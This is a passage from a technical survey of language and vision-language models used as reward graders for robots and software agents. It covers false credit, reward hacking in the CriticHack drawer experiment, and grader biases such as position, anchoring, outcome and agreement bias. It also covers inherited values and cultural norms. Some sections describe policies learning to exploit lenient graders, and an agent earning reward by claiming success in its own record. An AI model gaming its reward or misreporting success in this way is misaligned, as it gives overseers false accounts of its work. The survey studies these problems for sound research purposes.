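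SayCan uses the product to choose actions, not to train an agent, but reinforcement learning arrives at the same product through trial and error. Suppose a language model gives a reward of 0.5 for removing a spill with the vacuum cleaner and 0.2 for removing it with the sponge. If the robot succeeds at the rates above, the average reward per attempt is 0.05 with the vacuum cleaner and 0.16 with the sponge. The robot therefore learns to use the sponge without anyone having to estimate what it can do.

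This works only if the grader can tell success from failure. If a skill succeeds with probability p, and the grader also pays for a fraction f of the failed attempts, an attempt earns on average

reward × (p + (1 − p) × f)

When f is 0.3, the vacuum cleaner earns a reward of 0.185 and the sponge earns 0.172, so the robot learns to try the vacuum cleaner even though it usually fails. The vacuum cleaner earns more than the sponge once f passes about 0.27. Skills that usually fail gain the most from false credit because the grader has more failures to mistake for successes.

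### Good graders that can't predict the next step

In a 2024 comparison of reward methods, Klissarov and colleagues found that a language model can be a useful grader even when its knowledge of what actions do is poor. They tested direct scores, preferences, reward programs and embedding similarity in four settings: MiniWob (small tasks on web pages), Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld (a simulated robot arm). Llama 3 judged the text and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, judged the images. The agents received no other reward.

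Preferences were the only method that worked in all four settings. Direct scores did nearly as well on the web tasks, where episodes are short, but fell far behind in NetHack. Embedding similarity did worst overall. Reward programs depended heavily on extra information about the environment. In MetaWorld, the programs GPT-4o wrote for camera images led to a success rate of 0 percent, which rose to 79 percent when GPT-4o also had an expert demonstration. Once the researchers had adapted PaliGemma to the robot tasks, preferences averaged 89.9 across the settings, compared with 86.3 for human-designed rewards.

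Klissarov and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose the actions itself. GPT-4o was more capable than either grader, but it matched the preference-trained agents only on the web tasks. To find out why, the researchers tested how well language models could relate actions to their effects. In one test, they gave a model an observation and an action, and it had to choose between the true next observation and a random one. In the other, they gave it two successive observations, and it had to choose which of two actions had come between them. Models did rather poorly on both tests. When a model had to produce the next observation, it was right 65 percent of the time on the web tasks, 28 percent in Wordle and never in NetHack. These failures may explain why GPT-4o played badly, although the researchers think other factors contributed in Wordle.

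A grader can do without this knowledge because of how the value of an action breaks down. Leaving aside immediate rewards and discounting, it is

value of action = sum over next states of P(next state | state, action) × value of next state

A language model that chooses actions has to predict which state each action will lead to and judge how good that state is. A model that only rewards another agent needs just the second judgment, because the environment shows which state came next. Suppose a language model gives "grab" a 90% chance of getting the key and "push" a 10% chance, when the reverse is true. If the model chooses the actions, it grabs and usually fails. If it instead rewards an agent for holding the key, regardless of how the agent got it, the agent soon learns to push.

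This separation has a limit, because the value of an intermediate state depends on what the agent can do next. Standing beside a suit of armor is progress only for an agent that can wear it. Klissarov and colleagues collected preferences over observations from throughout each episode, not just the end. This makes the reward informative early on, but it also lets in mistakes about what the agent can do.

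Sometimes the grader fails earlier, because it can't interpret the images. In sweep-into, a MetaWorld task in which the arm sweeps an object into a hole, agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15 percent of the time. The model also had a perplexity of 16 on captions of the images, which means it was about as uncertain about each next piece of text as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options.

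The researchers then fine-tuned PaliGemma on images with captions written by GPT-4o. About 100 image-caption pairs were enough to raise the agents' success substantially, and the model's scores on general tests of image understanding hardly fell. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model to choose actions instead, it lost its earlier knowledge whenever it improved much on the task.

The captions described the images and did not directly teach the model what the arm could do. So the original problem probably came from PaliGemma misreading the images rather than from incorrect priors about sweeping.

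### False credit in robot videos

Vision-language models that grade robots from video often miss the detail that decides the outcome. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each had succeeded. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.50. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way in. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks of that kind.

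When Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, one of the two best models, they found that it tended to resolve doubts in favor of success. Poor vision alone would produce errors in both directions. In one case the model concluded, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." It approved attempts in which the target bowl was upside down throughout, so the robot could not have put anything in it. In another video the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. The researchers inspected only a small share of the errors and had no fixed protocol, so these cases don't show how common the problem is. Two of the failure detectors that other teams had fine-tuned had the opposite fault and answered "failure" to almost everything.

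Videos in which the camera doesn't show the task at all give better evidence that an inherited expectation is involved. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators, including current frontier models, on 1,117 videos of real robots. Most evaluators that compared two frames at a time reported progress even when neither frame showed evidence of it. No evaluator had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient. An answer given without evidence must come from the model's expectations or from how the question is posed.

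This expectation is often right because robots usually make progress in the videos people keep. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models over-reward bad behavior because robotics researchers filter out failures. They compared three reward models with human rankings of the same robot attempts. The models ordered 72 to 77 percent of pairs as people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 percent for tool use. In one video, a robot told not to hit a bowl knocked a lid into it, and all three models gave it high rewards. Adding videos of real failures to the prompt of one model, GVL, improved its agreement with people.

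Liang and colleagues tested reward models on videos in which a robot appears to do a task but fails. The robot wipes with an empty gripper, presses a switch that doesn't flip, or puts the right object in the wrong place. They counted how many of these failures scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. Few did when OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored the videos, but half or more did with three of the specialized robot reward models.

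All the evaluators are worse at detecting setbacks. GPT-6.1 Sol did best overall at telling forward steps from backward ones when it compared two frames at a time, but it caught only 36 percent of the backward steps, and two thirds of the steps it flagged were not backward. When it was given the whole sequence of frames, only about a quarter of its flags were wrong, but it caught just 24 percent of the backward steps. A popular test of reward models doesn't reveal this weakness because it measures whether scores rise over time in successful videos, so a program that scores frames by elapsed time alone gets a perfect result.

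### Robots trained on false credit

These experiments are indirect evidence, since no robot learned from the scores. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence by training a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model built on a vision-language model. The upper drawer was already partly open, and pulling it further looks a lot like opening the middle one.

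| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer with other objects put back | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Robots trained on true completion had the same starting policy and learning algorithm, so the reward caused the difference. On a physical robot, the share of wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent before training to 24.2 percent after training on Robometer, and to 10.0 percent after training on true completion. Success rose with both rewards, so a designer who tracked only success would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

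This could have happened even if Robometer gave the wrong drawer no higher reward than the right one. Training of this kind often penalizes drift from the starting policy. When it does, each outcome's new share is ideally proportional to its old share times exp(β × reward), as in preference training for a chat model.

Suppose 17 percent of attempts succeed, 14 percent open the wrong drawer and 69 percent achieve nothing, with average scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. If β is 2, the shares become about 35, 23 and 42 percent. Wrong-drawer failures become more common, even though they score lower than successes, because they mostly replace attempts that score even lower. The attempts that achieve nothing also make the reward model look accurate. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time.

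A designer can therefore look for this problem before training by checking whether any kind of failure scores well above the attempts it would replace. Luo and colleagues used this check on a block-stacking task to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent in the arrangement they predicted, and did not raise it in the other two.

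To fix this, they rendered each video again with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, which produced the last row of the table. An opened upper drawer then appears closed and adds no reward. This removes credit for acting on the wrong object, but it wouldn't help when the robot presses a switch without flipping it.

Stricter grading can help with unfinished actions. *VLAW* (2026) found that its vision-language grader was too lenient when it answered only yes or no, so the paper counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of failures counted as successes. A higher threshold can also reject real successes, and *RoboReward* shows that graders already underrate some of those. In FailBench, cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy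 by about 2 points, correcting 223 answers but making 160 correct ones wrong.

As of November 2026, Liang and colleagues consider the best evaluators good enough to pick the most complete of several attempts or to filter training data, but none reliable enough to reward a robot step by step, where the policy keeps adapting to whatever the grader gets wrong. Some of the missing evidence may never be visible in video. Four of the sources in FailBench also recorded forces or sound, which might reveal whether a gripper had grasped an object or missed it, but none of the 13 models received those recordings.

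## Human-like errors of judgment in the grader

A grader that has all the relevant information can still misjudge it, sometimes in the same ways people do. People rate a decision more highly when it happens to turn out well, and their estimates move toward a number they have just heard. Researchers have found similar errors in language models, mostly by having the models answer questions or score text. Whether an error would also affect an agent depends on how the designer turns the model's judgments into a reward.

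The reward model sees a caption but not the prompt in which the language model judged it. Write the language model's score for a caption x in a prompt c as

score(x, c) = q(x) + e(x, c)

Here q is the score the caption deserves, c is everything else in the prompt (other captions, their order, earlier scores), and e is the error. A network fitted to many such scores ends up close to

q(x) + the average of e(x, c) over the prompts that contained x

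If that average is the same for every caption, it shifts all the rewards by the same constant and doesn't change their ranking. If it differs between captions, more labels make the estimates of the distorted rewards more precise but don't remove the distortion. A preference for long captions can therefore persist however many labels are collected, as can omission bias, the human tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act.

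### Favoring the first option

Language models often favor the option they read first. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges comparing the overall quality of two answers gave the same verdict in both orders about 70 percent of the time. In another 16 percent of comparisons they chose whichever answer came first, and in 5 percent whichever came second. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that moving the better answer from first place to second made 53 percent of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts wrong, compared with 8 to 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

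Suppose caption A deserves a reward 1 higher than caption B, and the caption in first place gets a bonus b in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the order is random, A wins this fraction of the comparisons:

½ · σ(1 + b) + ½ · σ(1 − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, estimated a bonus of about 1.18 for four older chat models. With that bonus, caption A wins 90 percent of the time when it comes first and 46 percent when it comes second. The average is 68 percent, which gives a fitted difference of 0.74. Averaging the two orders keeps the bias from favoring either caption, but the bias still shrinks the difference between them. If the designer adds this reward to a task reward, that shrinkage changes the balance between the two.

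The designer has to randomize the order in which the program shows moments from an episode. If the earlier moment always comes first, it always gets the bonus for being first, and the reward model learns to undervalue progress.

Randomizing the order of the captions also can't correct an arbitrary preference for one caption's content. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose at random among equivalent options. In some cases a model gave the same answer in more than 90 percent of 50 tries. If a grader picked one of two equally good captions 97 percent of the time in both orders, the reward model would score them about 3.5 apart. A grader that is allowed to answer "neither", as in Motif, can report a tie.

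### Valuing an event relative to its neighbors

Hayes and colleagues studied language models as choosers, not graders. The models played slot machines described in text, aiming to win as much as possible. In one of the five tasks, eight machines came in four fixed pairs, whose machines paid on average $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. In each round the model chose a machine from one pair, and later prompts listed what both machines had paid. After 60 rounds, the model had to choose one machine from every possible pair of the eight, without seeing any further results.

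A model that has learned how much each machine pays will choose the $21 machine over the $18 one, but a model that has learned only which machine did better in its own pair will choose the $18 machine, because it usually paid more than its partner while the $21 machine usually paid less. In 16 of the 28 choices, the better machine from one pair faces the worse machine from the same or another pair. The machine that did better in its pair pays more in 10 of those 16 choices, so a perfect player picks it 62.5 percent of the time.

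The four models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, picked it 72 percent of the time. When the prompt stated which machine had paid more in each round, they picked it 93 percent of the time. Across all five tasks and 1,200 runs, these added comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75 to 82 percent but lowered accuracy in the final test from 77 to 73 percent. The models showed a significant relative bias in two tasks with the plain prompt and in four with the comparisons.

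Hayes and colleagues described the behavior with a formula for the value v that a model attaches to a payoff:

v = (1 − ω) · x_abs + ω · x_rel

The absolute term x_abs places the payoff between the smallest and largest seen so far in the whole task. The relative term x_rel compares the payoff only with others in the same round, so with two machines x_rel is 1 for the better payoff and 0 for the worse. The average weight ω was 0.13 with the plain prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons. In an earlier study, the same researchers nearly eliminated the bias by telling models to estimate each machine's expected payoff before choosing.

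For this bias to distort an agent's reward, the grader's score for an event would have to depend on the other events in the prompt. Each event would also have to keep appearing with the same other events, as happens when a designer grades one room or one game level at a time. Finally, the agent would have to choose between events from different rooms or levels, so that the difference in scoring scales affects its choice.

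Graders' scores appear to depend on the other items in the prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had language models grade 25 unrelated items at once. Moving the items into new random batches changed 11 to 22 percent of small models' decisions about harmful comments and student answers, and 6 to 15 percent of somewhat larger models' decisions. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, only 3 to 4 percent changed. More than half of the changes remained after taking a majority vote over nine orders of each batch, partly because reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it. These results show that the neighboring items affected the decisions, but not that the models valued items relative to their neighbors, as the slot-machine players did.

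Suppose the household robot can repair a burst pipe, fix a dripping tap or pick up a sock. The designer has a grader with an ω of 0.26 grade the house room by room. In the bathroom, the grader sees the pipe and the tap together. In the hall, it sees the sock next to a moment when nothing happens, which is worth 0.

| Event | True worth | Neighbor in the prompt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the pipe | 1.0 | Tap | 0.74 × 1.0 + 0.26 × 1 = 1.00 |
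| Fixes the tap | 0.5 | Pipe | 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0 = 0.37 |
| Picks up the sock | 0.2 | Nothing happens | 0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 1 = 0.41 |

The sock now gets a higher reward than the tap, so a robot with time for only one job leaves the tap dripping. Swapping the order within each prompt or collecting a million labels doesn't help, because the tap still always appears with the pipe. Mixing the rooms so that each of the three events appears equally often with each of the others does restore the right order. The rewards then average 1.00, 0.50 and 0.15, but the gaps between them are still slightly off.

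Asking the grader to choose between captions instead of scoring them doesn't solve the problem either. If the grader compares only captions from the same room, the reward model could add 10 to the reward for every caption in the hall and still fit every label, even if the grader were perfect. Comparisons between rooms are needed to put all the events on one scale.

Another possible remedy is a common reference point. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) adds an example with a known score to the prompt to keep the judge's scale consistent. For the robot, the judge would need the same example in every room, or it could still score each room on a different scale.

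### Anchoring on an earlier score

When a grader scores an episode step by step, its prompt may still contain the previous step's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how such a score affects eight models. The models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random "prior score" below the pass mark of 4. Seven models gave lower ratings in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. In a follow-up test, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the information reduced the effect.

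In classic anchoring, people's estimates follow the number they have heard. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at a few cases and found that showing the models a prior score lowered their ratings, but the value of that score mattered much less. The models may have been responding mainly to the information that an earlier version had failed.

A random earlier score should lower most rewards by a similar amount, and a constant shift doesn't change preferences between captions. The danger is greater when the earlier score depends on what the agent has just done. Suppose each score is 70 percent the current event's value and 30 percent the previous score. Washing a mug is worth 1, and walking away from the sink is worth 0. After an event that scored 0, the robot washes the mug and gets 0.7, then walks away and gets 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If it usually leaves the sink after washing something,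 the reward model learns that leaving the sink is worth up to 0.21, and the robot can collect that reward without washing anything. Grading each step in a fresh prompt avoids this.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. In a classic test, people rate a physician's decision to operate on a heart patient despite a small, known risk of death. When *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated the test, the average rating on a scale from −3 to 3 was 1.66 if the patient lived and 0.88 if the patient died.

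If luck decides the outcomes, fitting a model to many labels removes much of the harm. With those ratings, a decision that succeeds with probability p gets an average score of 0.88 + 0.78p, so decisions with better odds still score higher. Rare disasters are an exception. If the house robot skips its pipe check, there is a leak on 5 percent of days. Those days lower the average score for skipping by only 0.05 × 0.78, or about 0.04, however much a flood costs the owner.

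A model that learns from a single outcome cannot rely on such an average. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had 11 models write a lesson from one run of a routine task and then choose a tool for the next run. One tool had worked 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent, and the models could see the full record. After the better tool failed by chance, models that had the lesson in their prompt chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the prompt had an irrelevant note instead.

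Some of those switches were defensible, because a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken when the record didn't state that failures were independent. The effect was more than four times as large in those cases. An instruction to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand lowered the rate to 7.5 percent.

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of how knowing the outcome affects a grader's usefulness. They trained a small language model on text-based household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. A grader called JEV scored every action, and the researchers added its scores to a reward for completing the task. They varied how much of the episode JEV saw and what they asked it. The table shows how many tasks the trained agents completed.

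| Question to the grader | Saw the episode up to the action | Saw the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 69.3% |
| Did this action help? | 78.3% | 82.9% |

Agents trained only on task completion reached 72.8 percent. When the grader has seen the whole episode, the question "Will the task succeed?" has the same answer for every action. Actions that changed nothing therefore averaged 0.58, almost as much as the 0.63 for actions that completed a subgoal. The grader's answers are correct, but the question produces the same effect as outcome bias. When the researchers asked whether the action had helped, actions that changed nothing averaged 0.30 and those that completed a subgoal averaged 0.66.

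With that question, knowing what happened next improved the grading. In one episode, the agent put a mug in the cabinet before heating it. The grader gave this step 0.79 when it had seen only the steps so far, and 0.60 when it had seen the whole episode. Its score for opening the microwave rose from 0.20 to 0.76. In a shopping task, even the question about success led to better agents than training on outcomes alone, so the damage doesn't occur in every task.

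A grader given only the result can't make these distinctions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated support desk. When a fault left the final reply unchanged, a judge given only the request and the reply flagged faulty runs exactly as often as clean ones. When instructed to check every step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

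### Approving what the agent did

In the FailBench robot videos, one of the best graders tended to grade doubtful cases as successes. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found the same tendency in a dozen models and named it agreement bias. The models judged about 1,300 attempts by agents using websites and desktop programs. They recognized 80 to 96 percent of the successes but only 34 to 78 percent of the failures. Gemini 2.5 Lite caught the fewest failures and GPT-5 the most.

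Taking a majority vote over repeated answers hardly helped. On failed web tasks, a typical model was right only 48 percent of the time, so the majority was often wrong too.

To remedy this, the researchers first show the model only the task and the opening screenshot, and ask it to describe what a good attempt would involve. They then show it the actual attempt and ask it to judge that attempt with its own description in the prompt.

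| Model | Failures caught | Failures caught, two steps | Successes recognized | Successes recognized, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The largest gains were 25 points in failures caught and 14 points in overall accuracy, both for GPT-4.1 Mini. Andrade and colleagues also used a grader to give agents feedback while they worked. A web agent completed 45 percent of its tasks alone, 46 percent with an ordinary grader and 54 percent with the two-step grader. A simulated robot hanging up a tool succeeded 24, 16 and 32 percent of the time in the same three conditions. These experiments measured agents' behavior, but no agent was trained on the grader's verdicts.

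A grader that is equally lenient toward every kind of failure still ranks approaches correctly, as long as it approves successes more often than failures. But some failures look more convincing than others, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose a shopping agent has to buy the cheapest phone case, and the grader approves 94 percent of successes. Taking the first search result works 30 percent of the time, and the grader approves 80 percent of the failures because the purchase looks complete. Sorting by price works 70 percent of the time, and the grader approves only 20 percent of the failures because they are obvious. Taking the first result gets an average reward of 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.84, while sorting gets about 0.72, and collecting more labels from the same grader won't change that order.

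Graders also tend to agree with claims in the prompt. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools for checking an agent's work, along with a false note about an expert's verdict. The note led judges to reverse up to 40 percent of their correct verdicts. On four of five datasets, notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success, so leniency alone does not explain the effect. The effect was about half as large when the note appeared in the middle of the agent's own record. An agent might therefore learn to earn reward by writing that it succeeded.

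### Where the errors come from

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces cognitive biases in language models to three sources: human errors in the training text, the network's design, and training on ratings from biased people. The design can produce order effects without any human example, because these networks process each word using only the words before it. Agreement bias may come partly from the ratings, if people reward answers that please them.

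Relative valuation seems to begin before chat training. Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma 7B, a base model, on the eight slot machines. With the plain prompt, it picked the machine that had done better in its own pair 61 percent of the time, close to the ideal 62.5 percent. That rose to 91 percent with the added comparisons. This fits Itzhak and colleagues' finding that models with the same base share patterns of bias, though neither result shows that the bias was copied from human writing.

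Some of the errors run in the opposite direction from human ones. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on six biases, and only anchoring clearly ran in the human direction. Four others, including framing and loss aversion, leaned the opposite way in every model, although with five questions per bias, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. Correcting a grader for the usual human bias could therefore make it worse.

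Newer models seem to make fewer of these errors. In Nakayashiki's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after a chance failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39 percent of the time. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier ones made on classic psychology tests, though those tests are so well known that the models may have learned the answers.

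More reasoning is a less dependable remedy. Zhou and colleagues found less bias in judges that reason before answering, but Kraishan found that reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and that longer reasoning didn't reliably help. In 67 to 75 percent of the cases where a false expert note overturned a correct verdict by one of two Claude judges, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note anyway. Changing the prompt may help more. When Kraishan told models to restate every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions that tested it, though five are too few to be sure of the effect.

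## Values, cultural assumptions and style from the base model

Two graders can agree on every fact and still reward different behavior because they have different values. Suppose the household robot has time either to finish repairing a shelf or to help the family set the table for guests. Neither choice is a mistake, so checking the grader for errors won't reveal whether it favors one. Language models differ in these preferences, and the clearest evidence comes from reward models that score chatbots' answers.

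### Freedom and love

Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored different answers highest for the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The top answers were variants of "Love" for the model built on Gemma and "Freedom" for the one built on Llama. Christian and colleagues then checked whether this difference held across ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama.

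They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored possible answers taken from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love". They also looked for the top answers among all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the two families' vocabularies share.

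When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The average ranks for the two families differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random rank from the family with the higher average would be higher than one from the other family about 61 percent of the time.

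On average, both model families, even the Llama-based models, which favor "Freedom", had more words about relationships (communion) than about individual goals (agency) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary covers five moral themes. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing. A model that ranks "obedience" highly as an answer to both questions may just be favoring a likely word. The difference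 for agency and communion is better evidence of a value because it reversed when the question changed from best to worst.

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should also appear in the language models they were built on. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that small versions of Llama and Gemma assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the same pattern in the chat models and in the pretrained models, which had not yet had any instruction or preference training.

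They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. To do so, they rearranged the formula for the ideal result of preference training, in which β sets how strongly the reward counts:

implicit reward = (1/β) · ln(p₂ / p₁) + c

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second model give to an answer, and c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. This is the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

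Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4. With β at 1 and c at 0, the implicit reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. But a meaningless fragment with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸ would get about 9.2, although neither model would ever say it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (p₁ + p₂) · ln(p₂ / p₁)

"Freedom" now scores 0.35, and the fragment scores almost exactly 0. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words ranked highest.

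In the real comparison, from a small Gemma chat model to a small Llama one, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. These results indicate that the difference arose before preference training, but they don't identify the text that caused it.

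### How much preference data removes it

The ten reward models came from several developers, who trained them in different ways. For a controlled comparison, Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. In the run they followed most closely, which used about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed quickly. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for words like "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "decision". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and part of the gap remained at the end.

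Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different source. The source made little difference, but more pairs narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and roughly 100,000 closed most of it. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. It still differed from the Llama and Gemma models at the largest amount of data.

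Two reward models from another team, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's values. The 100,000-pair figure comes from two small models, one training method and one kind of value, so designers shouldn't treat it as a general threshold.

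### From words to an agent's choices

These reward models scored one-word answers, and no agent learned from them. Whether the result applies to agents depends partly on how the designer builds the reward model. If the designer fine-tunes a language model to score captions, the reward model starts out with that language model's values. In Motif, Llama 2's values could enter the reward only through its labels, so more labels would reinforce those values instead of weakening them.

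Christian and colleagues also report mainly ranks, but an agent responds to the size of a reward. If the reward for repairing the shelf were only 0.01 higher than the reward for setting the table, the difference would affect the agent's choice only when the two options were otherwise about equal.

An experiment could use that choice between jobs. Researchers would fine-tune Llama and Gemma into reward models with the same labels, which would cover only other household events so that they don't determine which job is better. They would make the two jobs equally valuable to the family and equally hard, train several robots on each reward model, and count which jobs the robots chose. If the Llama-trained robots repaired more shelves than the Gemma-trained ones, the difference in values would have affected their behavior. Adding more labels would show how much preference data is needed to remove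 the effect.

### Where things belong and how close to stand

Cultural assumptions matter more often than a choice between freedom and love, because everyday tasks involve many of them. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes four reasons for putting an object somewhere when tidying: it fits the space, it is easy to reach if used often, it sits near related things, or people would expect to find it there. A language model's common sense mainly covers the last reason, whereas what is easy to reach, for example, depends on who lives in the house and what they use.

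Researchers often define the correct place for a household object by a vote. *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024) had annotators each choose between one and five places for an object, and ranked the places by their votes. Housekeep's answer key also came from crowd workers. Voting can hide large minorities, and training a robot on such preferences makes the problem worse. Suppose 60 percent of households keep ketchup in the fridge and 40 percent in a cupboard, and a language model's choices match those shares. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward for the fridge is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the reward for the cupboard. The policy that maximizes this reward puts the ketchup in the fridge in every household, including the 40 percent that don't want it there.

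Politeness raises the same problem. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that no distance between a robot and a person is right everywhere, because people's preferences vary with situation, culture and personality. Designers have traditionally written personal space into a robot's navigation as a penalty with an adjustable weight. *SoGuDiff* (2026) describes a newer approach in which a vision-language model scores possible movements and the designer can reword its prompt for different conventions. If the designer doesn't reword it, the model's default applies. In a corridor where the robot can keep at most 0.9 meters from a person it passes, it would go by if the default minimum were 0.8 meters but wait if it were 1.2 meters.

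There is little evidence about whose distance or whose kitchen a language model assumes. The tests for driving and manners are more informative.

### Local rules of the road

*GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) contains 5,053 multiple-choice questions about real driving scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The right answer often depends on the country. For instance, drivers are usually allowed to turn right at a red light in China and the United States, but generally not in Japan, Singapore or the United Kingdom. The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from clues such as signs and license plates.

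For every open-source model tested, accuracy on the same kind of task varied by tens of percentage points between countries. The models lost accuracy mainly by failing to apply the local rule, rather than by misreading the picture. Supplying the rule in the prompt recovered much of the lost accuracy, but supplying the wrong rule reduced accuracy sharply, because the models followed it without checking whether it fit the scene. A designer who uses such a model to reward a driving agent therefore has to update the rules in the prompt when the car crosses a border.

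Language models that control cars can also inherit human drivers' undesirable habits when deciding whether to yield to pedestrians, according to *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026). Reward models can react to a person's identity. When Zhou and colleagues added a statement of gender or race, such as "I am a woman", to the better of two answers, seven reward models reversed between 15 and 55 percent of their correct verdicts. The worse answer was left unchanged, so some of the reversals may have come from the models penalizing any irrelevant opening.

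### Polite but wrong

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a general reward can work against local manners. In one of its scenarios, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell gift, and the local custom is to open it in front of them. General reward models preferred an answer that advised thanking everyone warmly and opening the gift later in private, which is polite but goes against the custom.

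Yuan and colleagues used seven general reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each question from CultureForest, a test of cultural norms. All seven scored between 54.5 and 56.2, worse than picking at random, which scored 56.9. A reward model trained on cultural judgments, no larger than the smallest of the seven, scored 58.9.

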